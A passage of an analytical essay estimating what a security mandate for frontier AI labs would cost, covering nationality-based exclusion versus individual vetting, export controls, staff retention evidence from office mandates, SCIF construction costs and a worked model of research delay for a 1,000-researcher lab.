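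An estimate therefore needs an assumption about citizenship. Suppose that 70 of 100 researchers are foreign-born or foreign-educated, and that 25 of those 70 are US citizens, 20 are permanent residents and 25 are neither. If the other 30 researchers are all citizens, a citizens-only rule would exclude 45 people. A ban on foreign persons would exclude at most the 25 who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and fewer if some of them are refugees or have similar protection.

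The split is invented, and a lab could replace it with figures from its own personnel records in an afternoon. In this example, excluding "non-citizens" instead of "foreign persons" bars 20 more of the 100 people, so the definition matters a great deal.

### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic has already had to exclude staff who are foreign persons from some work. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told the company it would need a license to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own employees because US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

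Just Security reports that Anthropic suspended both models worldwide because it couldn't screen its users by nationality. It also stopped its foreign-person employees from using them. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic began to restore access.

A foreign researcher at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters lost access to the two models, just as she would have if she had worked from home.

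Anthropic is not known to have published a measure of the research it lost. If 25 of 100 researchers worked at half their usual output for those 18 days, the group would lose about 0.6% of its annual output. If a mandate had the same effect permanently, the group would lose 12.5% every year, although the lab would have time to reassign people and hire replacements.

The government could still choose to exclude more people. Before the June letter, Trump administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that industry opposition kept the idea out of that month's executive order.

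About a week before the letter, President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies to secure their most advanced models. One form of help it lists, "assisting with personnel vetting", could keep foreign staff at work.

Government investigators can check intelligence records that a lab can't see. If they vetted a lab's staff, the lab might be able to keep foreign researchers whom it would otherwise exclude out of caution. The lab's costs could also fall because taxpayers would pay for part of the vetting. But a government offer to vet staff at willing companies doesn't guarantee enough investigators for several thousand people, or a quick answer about any one of them.

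### The OpenAI case and the argument for vetting

Labs have reason to worry about their own staff. On October 9, 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi citizen. Prosecutors allege that he entered an executive conference room without authorization and hid a recorder behind a television. They say OpenAI staff found it on September 30 and later found a similar device in his bag, according to the National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

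The charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum prison sentence of five years. The allegations are unproven. According to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, OpenAI has seen no sign that he gained improper access to weights, code or customers' data.

His lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). He pointed out that prosecutors had not charged his client with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, and said they had shown him no evidence of either. He also objected to the attention paid to his client's origin, writing that "where someone was born is not evidence of anything".

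When prosecutors announced the case, they had not publicly established that any foreign government was involved. The Justice Department has alleged that Alfozan was communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*).

Even if the allegations are true, they are weak evidence for excluding people by nationality. Alfozan had worked at Meta and, according to his LinkedIn profile, had lived in California since 2015, so a check of his employment history might have found nothing unusual. A review of foreign contacts might have raised questions if the alleged royal contact predated his hiring. A conference-room door that opened only for authorized staff would have kept out anyone without authorization, whatever their nationality.

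Two earlier convictions show that the danger can come from more than one country, and from US citizens as well as foreign nationals. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on the private data of the kingdom's critics in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Abouammo was a US citizen, so a citizens-only rule would not have kept him out.

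According to Constantin, Anthropic warned investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try. Basic identity checks should catch many of them without forcing anyone to leave because of nationality. Meeting new employees in person also makes this fraud harder, so an office culture helps security a little, but it doesn't reduce the cost of a deeper review.

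Anthropic also warned that states or competitors could pressure its staff after they joined. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells tools for detecting insider risks, told the Wall Street Journal that checking someone's identity and then trusting them can miss such cases. Despite his commercial interest, his argument is sound and supports the regular rescreening in the SenL tiers.

### Counterintelligence staff the labs already employ

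The labs are already hiring people to do this work. Anthropic hired 33 employees for counterintelligence roles between January and mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Ma, who cites figures Reuters compiled from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs. OpenAI hired 22 in 2026, up from nine in 2025. Most salaries at these companies and the chipmaker Nvidia range from $200,000 to $500,000.

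If all 56 people Anthropic hired over the three years are still there, it has about one of them for every 95 employees. Their salaries would total $11 million to $28 million a year. Anthropic already pays this without a mandate, so it belongs in the baseline, although only some of these people may work on vetting.

A mandate that applied to several labs at once would make such staff more expensive. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand already exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. The investigators in the earlier example might then cost more than $350,000 each. Even at twice that price, vetting a researcher would cost $7,000, far less than it would cost a lab to lose her.

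### Excluding by nationality or vetting each person

Just Security recommends vetting each person according to the harm their access could do. It bases this on technology control plans, the written procedures that defense contractors and chip companies use to manage foreign employees' access to controlled technology. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models would also face a review of their foreign travel, contacts and business ties. The few who could move raw weights would undergo a review similar to the one for a government clearance.

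The table applies three rules to the same 100 researchers. The share who fail or refuse individual vetting, one in 20, is a guess.

| Rule | Researchers excluded |
|---|---|
| US citizens only | 45 |
| No foreign persons | Up to 25 |
| Individual vetting | 5 |

The gap between the rules would be much smaller under a narrow mandate. If only ten of the 100 researchers worked directly with weights, and they had the same mix of nationalities, a citizens-only rule would exclude four or five. The lab could probably find them other research to do. If the secure area covered all 100, the rule would exclude 45 and break up most teams.

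A researcher excluded by nationality rules may join a competitor, and she would take what she remembers with her. The Chinese government recruits AI researchers through talent programs, so some secrets could reach other countries sooner than they would without the rules.

California law complicates individual vetting. An employer that orders an investigative report from an outside company must tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written consent and offer a copy. But Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. Just Security suggests that government investigators could keep the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation. This would protect the government's sources, but a researcher who failed might never learn why.

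Under present export rules, some people would need a license to work with controlled technology, however thoroughly they were vetted. Certain exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive controlled technology without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. A lab must apply for a license for each one and keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits. For technology on the military list, the government's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. A lab might therefore have to keep a Chinese researcher off certain weapons-related tests even if investigators found nothing against her. She could still do most other research, because few jobs at a lab involve controlled information.

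US employment law also limits whom a lab can exclude. It generally forbids discrimination by national origin and protects many non-citizens from discrimination over their citizenship status, with exceptions where a law, an executive order or a government contract requires citizenship. So a lab that built an SL5 site voluntarily would take a legal risk by admitting only citizens, but a mandate could require it to exclude everyone else.

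A US citizenship rule would do the most harm in London, where it could exclude most of Google DeepMind's staff from protected work even if the company built a secure office nearby. A mandate could accept British government vetting instead, as allied governments already do for some shared secrets. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists this question.

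## Whether researchers would leave and what pay would keep them

A researcher who passes the vetting may still not want to work under the new rules. To keep her, the lab could offer compensating pay, which is extra pay that makes a worker accept worse conditions. Suppose avoiding the rules would be worth $100,000 a year to her. If a rival offers her an equally good job without them, her lab has to pay her about $100,000 more. If her best alternative is a university post that she values at $80,000 a year less than her present job, an extra $20,000 is enough, and she bears the other $80,000 of the burden herself.

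### What technology workers would give up for days at home

The best evidence comes from job offers that people accepted or turned down. *Home Sweet Home* (Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia, 2025) compares the options that 1,396 surveyed US technology workers chose with the ones they rejected. It estimates that the average worker would give up about 25% of total pay for a job that was partly or fully remote instead of fully in person. The workers had an average of 2.4 options each, including any current job, and the average offer was worth $239,000 a year.

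In the economists' model, remote work and the logarithm of pay each add to a job's appeal. Dividing the weight on remote work by the weight on pay gives 0.296, so remote work would offset a pay cut of 1 − e^−0.296, or 25.6%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 10.5% to 40.7%. The estimate barely changed when the economists accounted for employer ratings, benefits and location, which are other ways remote jobs might have been better. The published version by Cullen and colleagues covers more than 3,000 employees and also gives 25%.

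Surveys that ask people directly what pay cut they would accept give lower figures. One found an average of 7.0%, and 15.8% among IT workers earning more than $150,000. Cullen and colleagues suspect that people understate the cut they would accept because an employer could use their answers to justify lower pay.

Companies don't seem to pay this premium. Cullen and colleagues also found that remote workers earned 1.1% more than in-person workers with the same employer, job title, location and experience. Employers may not have adjusted pay yet, or they may be using remote jobs to attract their strongest candidates.

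### Why lab staff may mind less, and why they may not

People who dislike working in an office tend to avoid jobs that require it. Suppose half of all technology workers would give up 45% of their pay to work some days at home, and the other half would give up 5%. The average is 25%, but a company could fill its office jobs from the second half for a 5% premium. Frontier lab staff accepted an office rule when they joined, so the 25% figure probably overstates what they would give up to work at home.

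But most of them did not accept a five-day rule. In the data from Cullen and colleagues, workers valued a hybrid job at about 26% of pay and a fully remote one at about 29%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If lab staff feel the same way, most of the value lies in having some days at home, and an OpenAI researcher could mind losing her last two days at home more than she minded giving up the first three. The selection argument is therefore strongest at a lab like xAI, where staff probably expect to come in every day, and for people at other labs who already do so by choice.

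### Who left after office mandates

In *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution*, Van Dijcke, Gunsilius and Wright (2024) used résumé records to study the office mandates that Microsoft, Apple and SpaceX introduced in 2022. In the quarter before the mandates, they had about 49,000 résumés from Microsoft, 29,000 from Apple and 2,800 from SpaceX. They compared each company with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of companies that had no mandate at the time and whose combined workforce had looked the same beforehand. Microsoft's mix came from a pool of 31 companies that included Amazon, Dell and Cisco.

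In the quarter after Microsoft's return-to-office mandate, the share of its staff below senior rank was about 1.7 percentage points higher than predicted. Employees who left had worked there an average of 111 days longer than expected. The shift toward junior staff was up to 2 points at Apple, which required one day a week in the office, and up to 5 points at SpaceX, which required full-time attendance. Stricter rules may therefore drive away a larger share of senior staff, though three companies are too few to establish this.

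Van Dijcke and colleagues detected no change in how many people left Microsoft. However, their method could rule out only changes larger than about 1.5 percentage points. Because only about 1.6% of staff left each month, departures could have nearly doubled undetected.

A larger study, *Return-to-Office Mandates and the Hidden Cost of Brain Drain* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2025), did find an increase. It followed more than three million employee profiles at 54 large technology and finance companies. Turnover rose by 13–14% after the companies announced mandates, with larger increases among women, managers and highly skilled staff. The companies also took an average of 63 days to fill vacancies, up from 51. At Microsoft's departure rate, a 14% rise would be only about 0.2 percentage points a month, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

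The same 14% rise in departures would be modest at a frontier lab. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 67% of OpenAI's. That is equivalent to about 11% of staff leaving Anthropic each year and 18% leaving OpenAI. The rise would add about 1.5 departures a year for every 100 people at Anthropic and 2.5 at OpenAI. But if the extra leavers were mostly senior, a lab could lose people who know how to run its largest training projects and who would be very hard to replace.

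### Rules that the office studies don't cover

The studies measure how people react to losing days at home, not to phone bans, monitoring, or limits on travel and later jobs, so a lab can't assume that a premium for attendance would also compensate staff for those. Mint reported that OpenAI already tells employees not to wear its logo in public and to use privacy screens on public transit, but these rules are much easier to accept than an interview about one's debts and relatives.

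Google DeepMind offers the closest evidence on secrecy. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced a tougher review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives figures from Zeki Data, which tracked 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules.

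The rules may have contributed, but several other things happened over the same period. Current and former staff told Nolan about aggressive offers from rivals, low morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. DeepMind had also moved many people from open-ended science to its Gemini models.

The ratio of hires to departures can also fall because a lab hires more slowly. If two labs each have 1,000 staff and lose 100, their departure rates are the same, but the one that hires 1,000 has a ratio of 10 and the one that hires 200 has a ratio of 2. The table shows Zeki's ratios alongside SignalFire's older retention figures.

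| Lab | Hires still there after two years | Hires for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

### What extra pay means to people with valuable shares

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal. If these employees valued days at home at 25% of their pay, the premium would be at least $375,000 a year. For the average offer in the study by Cullen and colleagues, 25% is only about $60,000. No one appears to have tested which figure is closer to what a frontier researcher would want. The higher one is possible, since Cullen and colleagues suggest that remote work may be a luxury that appeals more to high earners.

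Shares can encourage employees to stay or make it easier for them to leave. Labs usually grant shares that vest, meaning the employee comes to own them gradually over several years. An employee who resigns early loses her unvested shares, which discourages her from leaving unless a rival replaces them. OpenAI has weakened this incentive for new recruits. According to Quartz, it dropped a rule that made them wait six months before any shares vested, in order to compete for staff.

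Vested shares have the opposite effect. A researcher with $10 million in shares she can sell doesn't need her salary, so an extra $60,000 a year may not persuade her to keep a job she has come to dislike. In October 2025 OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*. That averages about $1.65 million for each of the company's 4,000 employees, though the sales were probably very uneven.

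Anthropic's planned stock market listing could give its staff similar freedom. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* notes that vesting conditions and staged limits on selling will determine when they can cash out. A mandate that took effect just after those limits ended would apply to many of them when they could most easily afford to quit.

A lab also has to decide whom to pay. Suppose that five of 100 researchers would leave without an extra $60,000 a year. The lab could keep them for $300,000 a year if it knew who they were. Otherwise it would have to pay all 100, which would cost $6 million a year, or $1.2 million for each departure it prevented.

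OpenAI has been willing to pay some people much more than others, with retention bonuses as high as $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match the very large offers Meta made to some of his staff in 2025 because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues, OODA Loop reported. A lab that took the same view when compensating staff for a mandate would have to raise everyone's pay. Anthropic could afford it, since its revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the 12 months before its filing, according to Mint, and $60,000 is less than 1% of that.

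### A mandate on one lab or on all of them

Most people who leave a frontier lab can find similar work nearby. According to Zeki, 60% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to three rivals: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Suppose four labs employ 100 researchers each, and a mandate would make ten at each lab want to leave. If they chose the same destinations as DeepMind's leavers, six would join a rival and four would go elsewhere. If only one lab faced the mandate, it would lose all ten. If all four faced it, the six would have much less reason to move, since every rival would have the same rules. If they all stayed, each lab would lose four people instead of ten, and the industry would lose 16.

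The lab would also fall further behind its rivals than its own losses suggest, because they would gain six experienced researchers. The industry as a whole would lose no researchers through those six moves, though the moves would interrupt projects. The cost to one lab therefore exceeds its share of an industry-wide cost.

The pay needed to keep a researcher would also depend on whether other labs had the same rules. A lab that was the only one with a mandate would compete with labs offering the same job without the restrictions, so it would have to pay the full $100,000 in the opening example. If every lab had the same rules, the researcher's best unrestricted alternative might be the university post, and $20,000 would keep her. Her lab would save $80,000, but she would dislike the rules just as much. A small rise in wages under an industry-wide mandate would therefore understate its burden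 on staff.

Van Dijcke and colleagues similarly expect a company with an office mandate to lose fewer senior people as its competitors adopt similar rules. Microsoft introduced its mandate early, when its staff could still move to many companies without one. Afterward, the share of its departing employees who joined larger companies instead of startups rose by about five percentage points. The economists found no sign of similar departures after Amazon and Google introduced mandates in 2023, but both had recently laid off many people, so the weak job market may explain the result.

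Researchers could still leave under an industry-wide mandate. A researcher could move abroad, perhaps to Mistral AI in France or Sakana AI in Japan, if the mandate did not cover those companies. She could return to a university, though she would probably have far less computing power there. She could also leave the field if she had sold enough shares.

A startup below the mandate's threshold may be the most attractive option. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three colleagues to start Discovery Loop. Well-known researchers can raise enough money to pursue expensive work outside a large lab, and Hurd says they tend to bring friends with them. A mandate would give such startups another recruiting advantage until they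 grew past the threshold.

### Whether mission and access could hold people

Researchers might accept difficult conditions because they believe in a lab's mission or want to work on its best models. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) reported that top researchers care about computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to choose their technical approach, as well as money. A mandate would not necessarily reduce their computing power, but strictly compartmentalizing information could reduce their influence and freedom.

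Anthropic has the best record of holding staff without matching the highest offers. Amodei said people stayed when he refused to compete with Meta's pay, and SignalFire's retention figures are consistent with this. OpenAI engineers were eight times more likely to move to Anthropic than Anthropic engineers were to move to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). But Anthropic was growing very quickly, so people who cared only about money also had a good reason to join and stay. Amodei has worried that some recruits come for the money instead of the mission, according to Axios.

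Meta's experience suggests that pay alone is not enough to keep researchers. It spent heavily to recruit leading researchers for its superintelligence lab, and several soon left. Only three of the 14 researchers who wrote its 2023 Llama paper were still at the company in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

DeepMind has also lost researchers despite its prestige. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, the lab's system for predicting protein structures, left for Anthropic in June 2026. By August, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and were "suddenly" asked to build products.

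A mission can stop keeping researchers at a lab when their work changes, and a mandate would change the work a great deal. A researcher who fears that a foreign state will steal dangerous models might see a secure site as proof that her lab takes its mission seriously, while a colleague who joined to publish and discuss ideas might feel that this is no longer the job he accepted. Anthropic says in its listing documents that its mission helps it attract staff, and warns that drifting from it could damage the company's culture, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*.

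If only one lab faced a mandate, access to the best models would do little to keep its researchers unless the lab was clearly ahead, because rivals have frontier models too. Access would matter more if every lab had the same rules, since universities and small startups could rarely offer anything comparable. Researchers would then depend on frontier labs in a way closer to how weapons designers depend on Los Alamos.

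## A worked estimate for a lab of 1,000 researchers

Suppose a frontier lab has 1,000 researchers who each work 60 hours a week, including ten hours at home in the evenings and on weekends. A mandate then requires them to do all their research at a secure site. The totals below are the author's calculations, not published findings. A research program that would have taken 12 months takes about 12.4 months with the most favorable inputs and more than 19 with the least favorable. Most of that gap depends on how many researchers the lab loses through vetting and resignations.

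### The inputs

Before the mandate, staff come in either three days a week, as at OpenAI, or 25% of the time, Anthropic's minimum. The secure site is a floor of the lab's San Francisco office (45 minutes from home), a Bay Area campus (75 minutes away), or a data center in another state. No site has an air gap at first.

| Input | San Francisco floor | Bay Area campus | Remote data center | Basis |
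|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly work hours lost to added travel, from three office days | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 4 | 0 | Assumed |
| The same, from 25% office time | 0 to 2.8 | 0 to 5.3 | 0 to 0.3 | Assumed |
| Weekly off-site work hours lost | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | Assumed |
| Weekly hours lost to entry and device rules | 0.8 to 4.3 | 0.8 to 4.3 | 0.8 to 4.3 | Low assumed, high borrowed from a survey of government staff |
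| Staff unable to pass vetting | 2% to 25% | 2% to 25% | 2% to 25% | Assumed |
| Departures, from three office days | 2% to 10% | 4% to 15% | 20% to 40% | 2% borrowed from studies of office mandates, the rest assumed |
| Departures, from 25% office time | 7% to 15% | 9% to 20% | 20% to 40% | Assumed |
| Construction per person | $91,000 to $260,000 | $146,000 to $567,000 | $146,000 to $567,000 | Borrowed from government and defense sites |

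None of these inputs is a measurement from a frontier lab. The best-supported numbers are the two attendance rules.

A researcher who now comes in three days a week would spend three more hours a week traveling to the floor, or eight more to the campus. In the low case, she travels in her own time and the lab pays her for it, so the lab loses no research time. In the high case, half of the added travel comes out of her working hours. The estimate never counts the same hour as both lost work and lost leisure. Anyone who moves to the data center would live 15 minutes from it.

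The low figure for vetting assumes that the lab vets people individually and finds useful work outside the secure site for some of those who fail. The high figure assumes a ban on foreign persons. Such a ban is a real possibility because the June 2026 settlement that restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff covered only two models, and Just Security warns that the government could take similar action against future models from any lab.

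This estimate counts resignations only among people who pass vetting, so nobody is counted as lost twice. At the Bay Area sites, the 25% baseline adds five percentage points to departures, assuming that one in ten researchers lives in another city and half of those refuse to move. At the data center, everyone has to move, so the baseline doesn't affect departures.

The share of labor the lab keeps is:

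Labor left = share who pass vetting × share of those who stay × share of working hours left

For the San Francisco floor with a three-day baseline, the low case is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.93, so the lab loses about 7% of its research labor.

### What the building would cost

The Air Force's National Air and Space Intelligence Center (NASIC) in Ohio has a secure office close to the size this lab would need. The office has 980 workstations in 255,000 square feet, or about 260 square feet each, according to Spearman's *NASIC unveils new intelligence facility*. Dayton Daily News' *Messer wins largest Wright-Patt construction contract* described the whole area as SCIF space. When the building was finished in 2024, DVIDS, a US military news service, reported that it cost $143 million, or about $146,000 per workstation. The total was less than the $156 million estimate in Rollins's *NASIC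 breaks ground for mission-extending construction project*.

Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025) puts the cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. The Ohio building cost about $560 per square foot, well within that range. At 260 square feet per person, the San Francisco floor would cost $91 million to $260 million for 1,000 people.

Large secure campuses can cost far more. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's new campus in St. Louis cost $1.7 billion, according to *Charting the course* (Reinhardt, 2026). It replaces a site with more than 3,000 employees, so it cost up to $567,000 per employee. That price includes parking garages, a utility plant, and unsecured rooms inside the secure building. Such rooms are unusual, but they would suit researchers who need the internet during the day.

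The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) estimates that secure construction for a large SCIF in the United States adds 70% to the cost of an ordinary office, or 140% if the space needs shielding against stray signals. Security staff who watch the builders add another 90% to 130% when there is shielding. The guidance expired in 2014, so it is a weak basis for current prices. But it suggests that supervising construction can cost nearly as much as hardening the building, and a lab that approves its own site might be tempted to save money on supervision.

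Over a 13-year lease like Anthropic's, the San Francisco floor would cost $7,000 to $20,000 per person per year. Paying staff for added travel could cost more. Suppose a researcher earns $1.5 million a year, roughly what OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged in 2025, and the lab pays her half her hourly rate for added travel outside working hours. With a three-day baseline, it would pay her $37,500 a year for travel to the floor or $100,000 for travel to the campus. For staff paid this much, the downtown floor could easily cost the lab less overall than a campus an hour away with lower rent.

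### From lost labor to delay

If research output falls by 10%, a 12-month program takes 12 ÷ 0.9, or about 13.3 months. But losing 10% of the labor may reduce output by less than 10%, because research also depends on computing power, which the lab still has. One way to allow for this is to raise the share of labor left to an exponent:

Program length = 12 months ÷ (labor left)^exponent

With an exponent of 0.5, a 10% loss of labor cuts output by about 5%, and the program takes about 12.6 months. With an exponent of 1, the same loss cuts output by 10%.

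| Site | Baseline | Labor lost | Months, exponent 0.5 | Months, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco floor | Three days | 7% to 45% | 12.4 to 16.1 | 12.9 to 21.7 |
| San Francisco floor | 25% | 12% to 49% | 12.8 to 16.8 | 13.6 to 23.6 |
| Bay Area campus | Three days | 9% to 50% | 12.6 to 17.0 | 13.1 to 24.2 |
| Bay Area campus | 25% | 13% to 55% | 12.9 to 17.8 | 13.9 to 26.4 |
| Remote data center | Three days | 24% to 62% | 13.8 to 19.5 | 15.8 to 31.6 |
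| Remote data center | 25% | 24% to 62% | 13.8 to 19.5 | 15.8 to 31.7 |

The upper ends are very unlikely because they require every input to be at its worst at once and the lab to replace no one before the program ends.

With an exponent of 0.5, a three-day office culture instead of a 25% one saves the lab between 0.3 and 0.8 months at the Bay Area sites and almost nothing at the data center.

The exponent is uncertain, but a lab's spending can give a rough value for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a lab spends its money as efficiently as possible, an extra dollar buys the same amount of research whether it goes to salaries or to computing. The exponent then equals labor's share of total spending. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With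 an exponent of one third, a 10% loss of labor would stretch the program to only 12.4 months. But the 2024 estimate is old, and it covers the cost of training a model, not everything a lab spends on research.

The relationship may also change when the loss is large. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. By one method they are good substitutes. By the other, which counts the large experiments a lab can run, they are close to perfect complements, so extra computing can't make up for missing people. In that case, the effect of losing researchers depends on whether researchers or computing power is scarce. A lab with more researchers than its computers can keep busy might lose 10% of them and barely slow down, while a lab with idle computers would lose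 about 10% of its output from the same cut.

### How AI agents could change the exponent

Agents could lower the exponent by doing work that people do now. If spending shifts from salaries to the computing that agents run on, human labor becomes a smaller share of the total. This shift may already be under way. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. At an exponent of 0.2, losing 10% of the human labor would stretch a 12-month program to about 12.3 months.

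Agents could also raise the exponent. Suppose they write code and run experiments almost for free, but only a person can decide which experiments are worth running. The lab's progress then depends on how many good decisions its people make, and when a researcher is missing, all of her agents may wait. At an exponent of 0.8, the same 10% loss would lengthen the program to about 13.1 months.

The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) helps explain which effect might be larger. It treats research as a set of tasks that are all needed and can't easily replace one another. Better AI does more research with the same computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. If agents mainly come to need less computing power for tasks they can already do, the human tasks delay more of the work and the exponent rises. If agents take over the human tasks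 quickly enough, the exponent falls. A mandate could therefore cost a lab more in 2028 than in 2026, then less by 2030.

### Which inputs decide the result

The next table starts from the low case for the San Francisco floor with a three-day baseline and changes one thing at a time. The exponent is 0.5 unless the row changes it.

| Change | Labor lost | Months for a 12-month program |
|---|---|---|
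| None | 7% | 12.4 |
| Half of added travel comes out of work | 9% | 12.6 |
| Entry and device delays reach 4.3 hours a week | 12% | 12.8 |
| Lost off-site work reaches 5 hours a week | 13% | 12.9 |
| The exponent is 1 | 7% | 12.9 |
| Departures reach 10% | 14% | 13.0 |
| The site is a remote data center and 20% leave | 24% | 13.8 |
| An air gap and compartments slow all research by 10% | 7% | 13.8 |
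| Vetting excludes 25% | 29% | 14.2 |
| Vetting excludes 45%, as a citizens-only rule might | 48% | 16.6 |

Vetting has the largest effect, and the commute has the smallest. Construction isn't in the table because it costs money but doesn't slow research once the site is open. Even at the $260 million minimum, construction would cost $20 million a year, or 1.3% of the researchers' pay at $1.5 million each.

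The 10% slowdown from the air gap and compartments is a guess, though plausible for a site built to the SL5 draft. This slowdown delays the program more than all three kinds of lost hours do at their highest values. The estimate also treats every researcher as equally valuable, so losing a few key people could delay the program much more than these percentages imply.

In this comparison of the three views of a mandate's cost, a delay of up to half a month counts as small and one of two months or more counts as large. Two months matters a great deal to a lab only a few months ahead of its rivals.

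A secure floor in the present office would add little to the cost of work if vetting excluded no more than about 3% of researchers, every other input stayed at its low value and there was no air gap. The exponent would also have to be below about 0.6. If the mandate covered only 100 of the 1,000 researchers, even the high values for the floor would lengthen the program to just 12.3 months, provided the other 900 could keep working without waiting for them.

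The cost would be large if vetting excluded about 23% of researchers, even if everything else went well. It would also be large if 23% of researchers left, or if an air gap and compartments slowed all research by about 11%. If the exponent were 1, excluding about 10% of researchers would be enough.

Between those limits, the time lost depends mostly on design. Choosing the floor over the data center saves 1.3 months in the low case, and vetting people individually instead of banning foreign persons saves 1.8. A lab could choose the floor itself, but the government might decide whether to ban foreign persons.

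### One-off costs and early preparation

If every researcher lost two weeks to packing, training and rebuilding tools during the move, the program would slip by almost half a month. That is about as long as the delay in the low case, but it would happen only once. Many of the departures and exclusions would also come at the start, and their effect would fade as the lab hired replacements.

*Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) says that builders can't renovate a SCIF while people are working in it, and that retrofitting may cost more than rebuilding completely. If the rule had already taken effect, displaced staff would need temporary offices that were also secure. Companies rent out SCIF space, but Area Development says there are few providers and the cost tends to be high.

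Government approval of a SCIF typically takes 12 to 18 months, and according to Area Development, new standards could double that. Under the SL5 draft, a lab's own security chief would approve the site, which should be faster. Construction could still be slow. The Ohio building took three and a half years from groundbreaking to completion, and the St. Louis campus took more than ten from the start of design.

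Getting suitable chips could take as long as getting suitable buildings. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips with security features that manufacturers have to include in the design, and they say current chips fall short. A lab that asked for these features only after a mandate might have to wait for another generation of chips to meet the full standard.

Early vetting offers the best value. If one investigator can vet 100 people a year, ten could vet the whole lab in a year for about $3.5 million. If they started on the day the rule took effect, the average researcher would wait six months, and without provisional access the lab would lose half of its research labor in the first year. Starting a year earlier would eliminate the wait.

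Building early is riskier because a mandate may never come. The lab could limit the risk by paying for the design and permits first. If those cost 10% of a $91 million conversion, it would spend about $9 million now and hold back the other $82 million until a rule looked likely. Researchers could keep using the floor as an ordinary office in the meantime.
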